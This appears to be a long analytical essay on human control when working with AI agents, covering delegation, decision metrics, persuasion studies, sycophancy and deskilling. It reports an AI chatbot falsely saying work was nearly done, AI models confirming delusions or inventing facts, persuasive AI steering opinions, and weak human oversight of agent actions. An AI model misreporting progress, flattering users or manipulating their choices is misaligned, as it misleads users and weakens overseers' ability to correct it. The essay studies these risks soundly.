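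Faster models would also make live work more practical. A programmer who gets a change back in five seconds can try it and ask for another before she loses her train of thought. If it takes ten minutes, she will probably start something else. Anthropic's hands-on users may have had this problem when they called Mythos Preview too slow. They would benefit more from a model that does the work faster than from one that starts responding sooner.

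### Which tasks suit which way of working?

The choice depends partly on how often delegated work comes back wrong. Suppose a task takes an agent one hour. If the user delegates it, she spends 10 minutes writing a brief and 10 minutes checking the result, and if the result is wrong she starts again. If she works live, she spends the whole hour with the agent, corrects its mistakes as they happen and gets a good result. The table assumes that each delegated attempt has the same chance p of failing and that her check catches every failure, so she needs 1/(1 − p) attempts on average.

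| Delegated attempts that fail | Her own time if she delegates | Time until she has a good result |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 minutes | 1 hour 29 minutes |
| 25% | 27 minutes | 1 hour 47 minutes |
| 50% | 40 minutes | 2 hours 40 minutes |
| 75% | 1 hour 20 minutes | 5 hours 20 minutes |

Live work takes an hour on both measures. Even if half the delegated attempts fail, delegating takes less of her own time, though she waits much longer for the result. Someone with plenty of other work might reasonably delegate, but someone who needs the answer before a meeting would do better to work live. In practice she would learn from a failed attempt and write a better brief, which favours delegation. But if her check misses some failures, the table makes delegation look better than it is.

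Many failures start with a misunderstanding in the first few minutes. When they do, users can get much of the benefit of working live by reviewing the agent's plan before it starts, then leaving it alone. There is more reason to stay involved when users can't say in advance what they want, when a mistake is easy to fix immediately but hard to fix later, or when users know things they won't think to mention until they see the agent go wrong.

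Data analysis in a large company often meets the last condition. The audience at Becker's talk gave examples. One person recalled that LinkedIn had about 5,000 tables with "impressions" in their names, so an analyst counting page impressions first had to know which table to trust. Another example was a field called "time_started" that first held a date, then only a month, and later a number of seconds related to when something finished. Nobody had documented when the meaning changed.

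An agent could write a good query and still get a wrong answer from such data. An experienced analyst probably wouldn't explain the field in her brief, because she doesn't know that the agent will use it. If she sees it in the agent's query, or notices a strange jump in a chart, she can explain the problem in a sentence. Thinking Machines' argument for a live channel is strongest in cases like this, where she needs to see the work in progress to realise that her knowledge is relevant.

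Anthropic's system card, by contrast, describes a task that suited delegation. Because of the time difference, a reliability team in London had to get a model running in a production environment with unusual constraints. The engineers were unfamiliar with both the task and the constraints. Mythos Preview worked through it step by step, fixing each error by looking at other environments, reading documentation and following traces of earlier changes. The goal was clear, and the engineers could tell whether the model was running. They had little local knowledge to add, so a live conversation would have used their time for little benefit.

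The same engineers couldn't delegate everything. According to Anthropic, Mythos Preview quickly found what was breaking when a system failed, but often mistook correlation for causation and didn't adjust when the evidence supported a different explanation. Anthropic therefore wouldn't let it fix production problems unsupervised. A wrong diagnosis might lead to a change that makes the failure worse before anyone checks the result.

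A task can also move from one kind to the other. Someone at Becker's talk suggested spending a day writing down where a company's data lives and how to interpret it, in a file that the coding agent reads before it starts. Nobody there had tested how well this works. If it works, the analyst has to explain "time_started" only once, and her colleagues can then delegate the same question without her.

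## How much do people decide when they work with AI today?

People can delegate a task to an AI and still make the decisions in it. An analyst who briefs an agent carefully and checks its work may decide everything that matters, while a colleague who works with the agent all afternoon may agree to whatever it proposes. So how people divide the work with an AI is only indirect evidence of who decides.

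Researchers can turn the three tests of a main decision maker (goals, understanding and the power to change the outcome in time) into four questions with measurable answers:

1. Who proposed the goal? The record of a session often shows whether the person stated it or accepted the AI's suggestion.
2. Could she explain the choice? An interviewer can hide the screen and ask what the AI chose, why, and what the main alternative would have cost.
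3. How often did she change the result? Comparing the AI's drafts with the final version gives a count.
4. Would the result have been different if her judgment had been different?

Researchers can't answer the last question from logs, which show only what happened, but they can come close with experiments. They can ask someone to work towards a different preference and see whether the result changes to match, or slip in a proposal the person should reject and see whether they do.

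People can also want something without having the means to get it. *Exploring Collaboration Patterns and Strategies in Human-AI Co-creation* (Zhang, Wang and Yi, 2025), a review of 134 papers on people creating things with AI, distinguishes agency from control. Agency is mainly about who initiates an action, while control is the set of commands and mechanisms that carry it out. A hospital manager who wants to keep a ward open but has no way to enter this in the rota system has agency without control.

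### Two people who approve 95 per cent

Suppose Ana and Ben each own a café and use the same AI agent to order supplies. In March the agent proposes 200 purchases to each, and each approves 190, or 95 per cent. Both want to avoid suppliers who deliver late, and ten of the proposals each receives involve such a supplier.

Ana reads the proposals and rejects only the ten from late suppliers. Ben approves proposals without reading them, except that when the phone rings he clicks "reject" to clear the screen, which happens ten times. Each proposal from a late supplier has a 5 per cent chance of appearing while the phone rings, so Ben stops an average of 0.5 of the ten unwanted purchases.

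In April both owners decide to buy locally, but neither tells the agent, and 60 of its 200 proposals come from distant suppliers. Ana rejects those 60, while Ben still rejects ten, so only Ana's purchases change. She was already deciding in March and Ben wasn't, even though they approved proposals at the same rate.

People can also have a low rejection rate because they made their decisions earlier. If Ben had told the agent at the start which suppliers to avoid, it might not have proposed them, and he could have approved every proposal and still got what he wanted.

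### The Human Agency Scale

Yijia Shao, who led the Collaborative Gym experiments, and colleagues introduced the Human Agency Scale in *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025). The scale has five levels of human involvement, which the table illustrates with a hospital rota.

| Level | Roles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| H1 | The AI acts alone | The system writes and publishes the rota |
| H2 | The AI needs minimal human input | The manager confirms the dates and the system does the rest |
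| H3 | The person and the AI are equal partners | They exchange drafts until they have one that works |
| H4 | The person leads and the AI assists | The manager writes the rota and has the system check it against the rules |
| H5 | The person has complete control | The manager decides every shift and the system enters what she dictates |

According to *Future of Work with AI Agents*, tasks at H1 and H2 suit automation, while tasks at H3 to H5 suit augmentation. Augmentation here means the technology complements the person, even if the result is no better than what they could achieve alone.

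The 2025 paper describes H5, the top of the scale, as work in which the AI can't function without continuous human involvement, whereas later work by Shao describes it as complete human control. A job can fit one description without fitting the other. For example, the work of the hospital's nurses with headsets could count as H5 under the 2025 description because the system needs what they tell it, even though it can overrule them.

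### Empowerment

Empowerment, a measure from research on artificial agents, puts a number on how much someone is able to change. It is the greatest amount of information that her actions could carry about what happens later:

empowerment = max I(A;S)

Here A is her action, S is the later state of the world, and I is the mutual information between them. The maximum is over every way of choosing among her available actions. Empowerment is the Shannon capacity of the channel from her actions to that state.

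Suppose a manager has four buttons, each labelled with a different rota. If every button reliably produces its own rota, her empowerment is 2 bits. If two buttons produce the same rota, only three outcomes are possible and her empowerment falls to about 1.6 bits. If the system publishes the rota it ranks highest whichever button she presses, her empowerment is zero.

Her empowerment also depends on the time horizon. If the system uses the rota she picks in the evening but returns to its default rota overnight, she has 2 bits of empowerment over tonight's rota and none over tomorrow's.

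If a person has zero empowerment over an outcome, she isn't deciding it, however many messages she sends. High empowerment is much weaker evidence that she is deciding it, because the measure covers what people could do, not what they actually do. Ana and Ben have equal empowerment because each could approve or reject any purchase. The measure also ignores whether people understand their options. If someone took the labels off the four buttons, the manager would still have 2 bits of empowerment but could only guess which button to press.

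Like any count of bits, empowerment ignores how much a choice matters, so choosing among 1,024 background colours for the rota scores ten times as high as choosing whether to close a ward. Calculating empowerment also requires a model of how each action affects later states. Such a model is easy to build for four buttons but infeasible for a whole hospital, so studies of real use rely on simpler measures.

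### Who leads in ordinary chats?

In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) applied the Human Agency Scale to 249,834 conversations from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot. The conversations came from a random sample of consumer conversations between 25 April and 9 May 2026. To protect privacy, Anthropic used its own tool to label each conversation with a language model and gave the Stanford researchers only grouped results.

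The model rated 72 per cent of conversations H4, with the person leading, and 18.2 per cent H1 or H2. The share rated H1 or H2 varied widely by task. It was 58.7 per cent for conversations about creating presentations but only 4.9 per cent for those about personal medical guidance. Shao and colleagues conclude that people mostly use the AI as a tool they direct.

In a chat, the person nearly always opens the conversation and says what she wants, so she can appear to lead even when the AI makes the decision. For example, a patient who asks whether to stop taking a drug and then does what the AI suggests has left the decision to the AI.

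In 41 per cent of conversations in the same study, users scored at the lowest level for breaking a task into steps, meaning they asked for the whole output at once. This fits poorly with the 72 per cent figure. Shao and colleagues describe the prevailing approach as "autonomous delegation".

The labels are also uncertain. For each kind of label, the researchers compared the model's answers with their own on ten conversations from another dataset. The two agreed 56 per cent of the time at first, and the researchers then revised the model's instructions until its answers matched theirs on all ten. Because they tuned the instructions on those same conversations, the perfect score is weak evidence that the model labelled the other quarter of a million correctly.

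The study also looked at what people did with the output, which is closer to a measure of what they decided. They used it unchanged in 21 per cent of conversations about trivial, reversible tasks, but in only 13 per cent of those with the highest stakes, such as contracts. Substantial reworking was the most common response at every level of stakes. It peaked at 60 per cent at the second-highest level and fell to 52 per cent at the highest, where more people asked for explanations instead. Shao and colleagues describe this shift as close scrutiny in one passage and as a possible weakening of oversight in another. Finding out which it was would require asking users afterwards to explain what they had accepted.

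Conversations also got longer as the stakes rose, from 6.5 turns on average to 12.4. The extra messages may come from users steering the AI or just repairing misunderstandings. Almost half of all conversations contained friction, such as a vague request or a wrong answer. A common remedy was to paste in text from a link or file that the AI couldn't open, which adds messages but no decisions. Challenging the AI's reasoning is closer to deciding, and when users responded to friction that way, the model classified the outcome as productive in 81.5 per cent of those conversations.

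These results cover only chat. They leave out Anthropic's agents and the programming interface through which companies build Claude into their own software. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Finds Businesses Are Mainly Using AI to Automate Work* (2025) reported that 77 per cent of companies' use through that interface followed automation patterns, often with the whole task delegated. The 72 per cent figure therefore applies only to people who chose to have a conversation, not to all work with AI.

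### Feeling in charge

When asked, people tend to say that AI gives them more control. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore between April and June 2025. The researchers, several of them at Google, collected diaries from the users, interviewed them and observed them at home and at work.

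Participants most often said AI made them better able to shape their lives, and this feeling kept them using it even after serious errors. One business owner asked a chatbot to make an investor presentation. It told her several times that the work was nearly finished, then failed ten hours before the meeting. She made the presentation herself but kept using the chatbot because she felt it had helped her so much elsewhere, including in leaving a religious cult.

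Some of the gains may have been real. A parent in Singapore used AI to learn enough about autism to judge whether their son's clinicians were competent. If the information was accurate, the parent came to understand the choices better.

Beacock and colleagues warn that an immediate boost to perceived agency "may not necessarily" lead to lasting capacity. They had no comparison group and recruited people who already used AI every day, so their results can't show how much the participants actually gained. The programmers in METR's first trial believed AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down, and people could similarly misjudge how much they decide when they work with AI.

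### Planning and execution

Coding agents leave a more detailed record than chats. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. A language model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and sorted them into planning (such as which approach to take and what counts as finished) and execution (such as which files to change). The model also attributed each decision to the person or to Claude. On average, people made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions and 20 per cent of the execution decisions.

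This is more direct evidence about decisions than the chat study, and it suggests that many people choose goals and leave details to the AI. But a percentage of decisions gives every decision equal weight. Choosing which files to delete, for example, counts as execution but may matter more than anything in the plan.

Some planning decisions may also be less independent than they look. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that when Claude Code stopped on its own, the most common reason, at 35 per cent, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. A user who picks one is making a planning decision, but from options that Claude proposed.

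People who know more about a task seem to delegate more of the execution while still directing the work. In the study of 400,000 sessions, an expert's instruction led to 12 actions on average, compared with 5 for a novice's, and expert sessions were more than twice as likely to end in success that Anthropic could verify. The same kind of model rated both expertise and success from the transcript, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Still, counting instructions would understate how involved these experts were.

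### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

In early 2026, Claude Code's default settings required users to approve each action, though they could switch to automatic approval. Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent for users with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for users with around ten sessions. Anthropic concludes that experienced users stop checking each action and instead monitor the work and intervene when something goes wrong.

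That is plausible, but the numbers would also fit people paying less attention. A user who approves each action can object by clicking "no", so she rarely needs to interrupt. Once she approves everything automatically, interrupting is her only way to object during a turn. So she can interrupt more often even if she objects less overall.

Longer turns could also explain some of the rise. Suppose a new user's turns contain 5 actions each and an experienced user's contain 12. If the new user interrupts 5 per cent of turns and the experienced user interrupts 9 per cent, the new user makes 1 interruption per 100 actions and the experienced user makes 0.75. The experienced user would interrupt more often per turn but less often per action. People who reach 750 sessions and those who gave up early may also have differed from the start.

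When people interrupted Claude Code, they changed the requirements in only 5 per cent of cases. In 32 per cent, they supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17 per cent, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. On complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask questions more often than people interrupted it, so the choices that reach a person depend partly on when the agent asks.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 per cent of requests to carry out an action, but rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presented. This fits the division between planning and execution. Most actions are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that people were careless. If one action in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9 per cent.

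In an experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Once in each session, it replaced the text of a request with an obviously dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers rejected the command. The rejection rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. The testers had none of their own code at risk, however, so people might be more careful with real projects.

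Anthropic used these results to argue for replacing manual approval with an automated check, which blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The check may well prevent more damage than a tired person does. But it screens for actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment, so it would let through a harmless change that the user would have vetoed. Since 14 August 2026, new sessions on most of Anthropic's individual and team plans have used the check by default. Any further fall in manual approvals will therefore partly reflect this default, so it can't be taken as a measure of users' trust.

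### Inside the AI laboratories

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, meaning that it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, this is AL4 on a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no person in the loop). At AL3, AI can do large parts of a task under close human direction. Anthropic based its ratings on internal work records, including Slack messages, and rated none of the work AL5.

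Mint reports that the share was under 1 per cent in February, while The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives 1 per cent in March. Either way, it rose very quickly.

"Leads" refers to doing the task, and the person may still be the main decision maker. A researcher could choose the question, write the prompt, understand the result and reject it if it isn't good enough, or she could accept whatever comes back. About 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August, so "supervises" might mean anything from reading each result closely to glancing at a summary.

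The share of tasks that AI leads can also rise while people lead as many as before. If a laboratory's staff lead 100 tasks and its AI starts leading 35 more that nobody had time for, the AI leads 26 per cent of the total. The remaining 74 per cent is not clearly a measure of what people decide, because AI may make important choices within AL3 work.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the 4–8 hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. The hours are an estimate of how long a person would need. OpenAI concludes that agents still need a lot of human steering, especially on complex work.

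But an intervention might be anything from a change of direction to a reminder of where a file is. The figure also covers only successful tasks, so we can't tell from it whether interventions made success more likely. When nobody intervened, the researcher may have already settled everything important in the brief.

OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to deploy a system. It also reports that high-level planning makes up very little of the text its agents produce. But the amount of text is a poor measure of influence. An agent might write 50,000 words of code and analysis and then one sentence recommending that the team drop an experiment. If the team always follows such recommendations, the agent is effectively choosing which experiments continue. OpenAI could check for this by recording how often researchers reject the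 recommendations and by occasionally planting a bad one to see whether they catch it.

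## Can a live AI partner weaken a person's judgment?

An AI can change a person's decision without overruling her, by changing what she believes or wants before she decides. If it speaks while she is still reading the problem, she may never form a view of her own.

This influence can improve her decisions, as when the AI points out a ward closure she had missed. It weakens her judgment if it makes her worse at noticing the AI's mistakes or at managing without the AI.

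### Suggestions that come too early

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite contrary evidence or one's own better judgment. Anchoring, a related tendency, is staying too close to the first figure or idea one meets. Suppose a patient has a cough, and an AI suggests that he probably has pneumonia before the doctor has examined him. She listens to his lungs and orders an X-ray, but doesn't ask about the pain in his leg, which would have suggested a blood clot. Her mistake is failing to collect contrary evidence rather than ignoring it.

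Some doctors already work with a live AI partner during colonoscopies, when they inspect the bowel through a camera. Detection software can draw boxes on the video around possible polyps (growths, some of which may become cancer). *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study by Troya and colleagues in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance when they used such software. The doctors may have searched more efficiently, or searched less and waited for the boxes.

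The harm from an early suggestion is easy to miss because the suggestion can also raise a person's score. In the earlier example, the person gets 70 of 100 yes-or-no questions right and the AI gets 80, with independent errors. Suppose she hears the AI's answer first and adopts it on half the questions where she would otherwise have disagreed.

| Out of 100 questions | She answers first | She hears the AI first |
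|---|---|---|
| Her answers that are right | 70 | 75 |
| Disagreements with the AI | 38 | 19 |
| AI mistakes that her answer would expose | 14 | 7 |
| Joint score if they settle every disagreement correctly | 94 | 87 |

Her own answers improve, but they now expose only half as many of the AI's mistakes. Her employer might conclude from the improvement that early suggestions help.

Few testers rejected the planted commands in Anthropic's experiment, which is recent evidence that people readily accept a machine's proposals. But the experiment didn't vary when the proposals arrived. To find out whether interjections make automation bias worse, researchers would have to give everyone the same advice and randomly choose whether each person received it before or after forming a view. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) lists timing among the factors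 that earlier studies found to affect reliance on AI. This makes it plausible that interjections worsen the bias, but doesn't settle the question for live systems.

People can also rely on AI too little. *Ethical and Legal Implications of Implementing AI in Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* describes "algorithmic aversion", in which doctors who have seen the software make mistakes become reluctant to act on its output even when it is right. An AI that interjects often and badly could cause the same reluctance.

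### Persuasion

An AI can influence people through argument as well as anchoring. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. They weren't told whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

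The human persuaders had strong incentives, including prizes of up to £1,000 for most groups. The debaters, who included four world champions, also chose the issues and were paid to prepare for about eight hours.

| Human persuaders | Their effect, compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
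| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said in their place. The last row compares these debaters only with the AI in the same experiment, so its two figures don't add up to the same total as those in the other rows.

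The most important result for Thinking Machines' argument is that the AI lost its lead over the coached debaters when Hackenburg and colleagues limited some of its conversations to roughly the debaters' message length and speed. The AI normally wrote 294 words per message with almost no delay, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. With the limits, the AI's effect fell by 4.2 points.

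This experiment is rare in changing the channel while keeping the AI models and the task the same. The wider, faster channel gave the AI more influence over the person. Because the limit applied to both length and delay, the experiment can't separate the effects of bandwidth and latency. Hackenburg and colleagues think the difference in influence came mainly from the number of factual claims, which fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12 under the limit.

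Participants had trouble telling which claims were true. Their sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of false claims (a correlation of 0.05), and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. So a channel that lets an AI make more claims and explain its work more fully, as hoped for in premise 3, could also make the person more likely to agree when the AI is wrong.

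There are good reasons not to apply these numbers directly to work. The researchers instructed the AI to persuade, which the developer of a work tool needn't do. The participants were also talking to a stranger about politics, whereas an engineer can test the code her AI recommends. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a level too small to detect. But to change the engineer's decision, persuasion only has to last until she clicks "approve", and a live partner can repeat its argument the next day.

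Changing someone's opinion is also different from changing what she does. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found no correlation between the two effects, and messages full of information about an issue did little to make people sign petitions. The fourth experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues measured an action by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased donations by an average of 6.6 pence, and the AI by 21.3 pence. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

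### Does a live voice persuade more?

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that GPT-4o shifted opinions 41 per cent more in conversation than with a static message, and GPT-4.5 shifted them 52 per cent more. Those conversations took place in turns, so the comparison doesn't show whether full duplex would persuade more. The later experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues also used text and strict turns.

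Speech could make an AI less persuasive by slowing it down. At 160 words a minute, the AI's typical 294-word message would take nearly two minutes to say. If its persuasive advantage comes from how much information it gives, a voice-only assistant would lose some of that advantage, but one that also shows information on a screen while it talks would not.

A voice could also make an AI more influential. According to *Whale You Go Green?* (2026), human-like cues can make people more likely to comply with a chatbot because the chatbot feels more like company. But Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which political messages were only slightly more persuasive on video than in text.

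In 957 debates between students and an AI, students who spoke repeated themselves more but explored a wider range of ideas than those who typed (Modi Jain and Wang, 2026, *Voice-based debate with an AI adversary is associated with increased divergent ideation*). This is only an association, and the study didn't measure whether anyone changed their mind, but it suggests that a voice partner need not narrow people's thinking. The AI was an opponent in these debates, which may encourage more independent thought than an assistant with a ready answer.

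### Conversations that distort judgment

An AI can also weaken someone's judgment by agreeing with her. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic. The team calls a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments aren't authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values.

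These conditions overlap with the tests for whether someone is the main decision maker. Someone with false beliefs doesn't understand the choices that matter, and someone who has absorbed the AI's values may be setting goals that aren't her own.

A transcript rarely shows what a person truly values, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. Language models rated each relevant conversation from "none" to "severe" on three scales:

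| Potential for | What counts as severe |
|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | The AI confirms a delusion or invents information |
| Distorted value judgments | The user systematically leaves moral judgments to the AI |
| Distorted actions | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of her life |

Severe potential for distorted beliefs was the most common, occurring in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two were rarer but still occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. When the researchers included moderate cases, the rate was about 8 per cent for conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5 per cent for health, and under 1 per cent for software development.

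They also found signs of actual harm, though more rarely. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, users seemed to have adopted distorted beliefs, and in 0.018 per cent they had acted against their own values. For example, some sent personal messages the AI had written and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". These rates are probably too low, because people who regret following advice may never return to say so.

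The ratings are imprecise. The model's rating was within one level of a human's in more than 95 per cent of test cases, but the scale has only four levels, and being one level off can mean rating a mild case as moderate. The 8 per cent figure shouldn't be read as the share of people who lost control of their relationships.

Most of the potential for distorted beliefs came from the AI endorsing what users already thought, often after they had asked for reassurance. Users gave conversations with moderate or severe potential more thumbs-up ratings than average. A developer who trains or judges a live partner by how much people like it could therefore make this problem worse without noticing. For example, OpenAI found that people preferred GPT-Live-1 to the old voice mode, but that preference doesn't show whether it was better for their judgment.

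In feedback that users chose to submit, moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, but one possible reason is that the kind of people who submit feedback may have changed. The study doesn't compare live voice with text.

### Losing the skill to disagree

A person can resist an AI's persuasion and still lose the ability to judge its work over time. Colonoscopy provides some of the best evidence because doctors have used live AI in routine practice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced detection software with those done without AI in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at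 least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent.

The study covered 1,443 examinations, and chance alone is unlikely to explain the fall. But the study was not randomized, so a change in the patients or the season could have caused some of it.

Pedersen and colleagues didn't find a decline in Norway in the share of colonoscopies in which doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before using the software, while using it and after its removal.

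| Doctors | Before | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no significant change from the first phase to the last in either group. This isn't strong evidence that there was no loss, because the confidence interval for experienced doctors still allows a fall from 28.3 to roughly 23 per cent, almost as large as the Polish one.

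The two studies also measured different things. In Poland, the doctors were still using AI in other examinations when the researchers measured their unassisted work, whereas in Norway the doctors no longer had the software. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss of skill may disappear once people stop using AI. Even if they are right, someone who works with a live AI partner every day is in the same position as the Polish doctors. She needs her own skill when the AI fails, while she is still used to relying on it.

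People who learn a skill with AI help may never acquire it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library with or without an AI chat assistant. The programmers had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, then took a quiz without AI. The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz and wasn't significantly faster at the tasks. The gap was largest on questions about debugging, which people need to find faults in an AI's code. The programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them themselves.

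People can lose a skill without losing control. Sharma and colleagues give the example of a traveller who forgets how to navigate by the stars but can still go where she wants using GPS. A programmer who forgets some syntax is in much the same position, but one who can't tell whether the code works has lost a skill she needs to direct the work.

### Does staying involved protect skill?

Supporters of live collaboration can reply that people who stay involved keep practising, unlike those who delegate. Shen and Tamkin's recordings give this some support. The researchers sorted the programmers who had AI by how they used it.

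| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
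| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

People who asked the AI for explanations or wrote the code themselves did much better than people who had it write everything. Those who kept returning to it for fixes learned the least, even though they interacted with it constantly. The groups are tiny, and the programmers chose their own approach, so the best learners may simply have asked better questions.

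Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern with 124 people solving logic puzzles. Participants first worked alone, then some could give up a few points to have the AI reveal the correct position of one object, and finally everyone worked alone again. Those who spent more of their time thinking before asking for help improved more. After the researchers accounted for this thinking time and initial ability, the number of requests made no difference.

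The researchers also randomly varied the price of help. Between the first and last phases, people without AI improved by 1.95 correct objects per minute, those with expensive help by 1.66, and those with cheap help by 1.32. The difference between no help and cheap help falls short of the usual standard of evidence. If it is real, live systems could hinder learning, because they make asking for help almost effortless. Shen and Tamkin observed that some programmers reread the instructions and thought for minutes while composing a question, and suggest that this helped them learn. A partner that can see the screen and answer a half-finished question would make that work unnecessary.

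None of these experiments randomly assigned people to work live or to delegate, so the reply remains untested. Evidence from colonoscopy suggests it is too simple. Doctors using the software hold the instrument and watch the screen throughout, yet the Polish study still found a decline. The software shared the work of spotting polyps, so staying involved in a task seems to protect only the particular skills a person keeps using.

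It is also hard to tell from someone's work whether she is keeping her judgment. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a study of competitive programmers, points out that two people can produce the same AI-assisted output when one uses AI to practise and the other uses it to avoid practice. Researchers would need to test them without AI to see the difference. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) says such experiments often find that people's work improves with AI while their skill without it stays flat or gets worse, though the result varies a lot with how the interaction is designed.

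### A fast channel with slow judgment

Designers face a conflict because good judgment sometimes needs the delay that a live channel removes. Cognitive forcing makes people think before they can rely on an AI, for example by having them commit to an answer or wait. This reduced over-reliance in experiments by Buçinca and colleagues in 2021, and Wu and colleagues cite evidence that giving help only on request can do the same.

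A person using a fast channel can correct the AI at any time and have it act at once, while the AI holds back its recommendations until she is ready for them. An interaction model that can choose when to speak could do this better than one that answers whenever a detector registers silence.

The simplest version is an AI that stays silent by default. It listens and keeps track of the work but speaks only when she asks or when waiting would be costly. The cost is that she may learn of a mistake later than she could have. A reasonable rule is to interrupt when

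p × L > c

where p is the chance that she is making a mistake she won't catch herself, L is the loss that an immediate warning would prevent, and c is the cost of interrupting her, including the harm to her own thinking. Suppose p is 10 per cent and an interruption costs two minutes. The AI should speak up if the mistake would waste an hour, since the expected saving is six minutes, but not if it would waste ten minutes. The AI has to estimate p and L itself, so it will sometimes be silent when it should speak. She should at least be able to set how cautious it is.

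Designers can also have the user say in a sentence what she would do and why before the AI gives its recommendation, which a voice channel makes easy. This preserves her independent judgment, exposes disagreements and gives her practice. But if she spends 30 seconds on each of 40 decisions, it adds 20 minutes to the session. In an emergency she may not have 30 seconds, and during a colonoscopy the doctor might have to go back over a section she had already passed.

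Committing to an answer first can also make people hold on to their mistakes. In four of the clinical studies that Campagner and colleagues analysed, clinicians who had already given a diagnosis mostly stuck to it when the AI disagreed, and were wrong more often than not. So it may help to ask people for a tentative view and what would change their mind, instead of a firm answer they may feel they have to defend.

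When the AI does speak, it can offer alternatives instead of a single recommendation. Participants in a workshop on education discussed generating several options to prompt teachers to reflect (Viberg, Cukurova and colleagues, 2026, *Protecting and Promoting Human Agency in Education*). A hospital system could show the manager one rota that closes a ward at weekends, one that needs more overtime and one that brings in temporary staff, with the cost of each. She would then have to decide what matters most to her.

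Reading three 80-word options takes a minute, compared with 20 seconds for one. The AI also writes the list, so it can steer the user by leaving out the option they would have wanted or by surrounding one option with bad ones. Asking for the user's view first gives some protection, because they can then notice if their own idea is missing.

Warnings might also help. According to *Whale You Go Green?*, people rarely notice manipulative turns in a conversation, but a warning at the right moment made them less likely to comply. A warning could also make people reject good advice, and an AI that manipulates someone may not recognise that it is doing so, in which case the warning has to come from something else that does.

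These designs need testing on more than user satisfaction. The thumbs-up ratings in Sharma and colleagues' study suggest that people may well prefer a partner that answers at once and agrees with them, so a developer who relies on ratings could end up removing the pauses. A better test would include some deliberately wrong advice, as Anthropic's did, and also have people do the same work alone a few weeks later.

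## Can people direct AI that works faster than they can follow?

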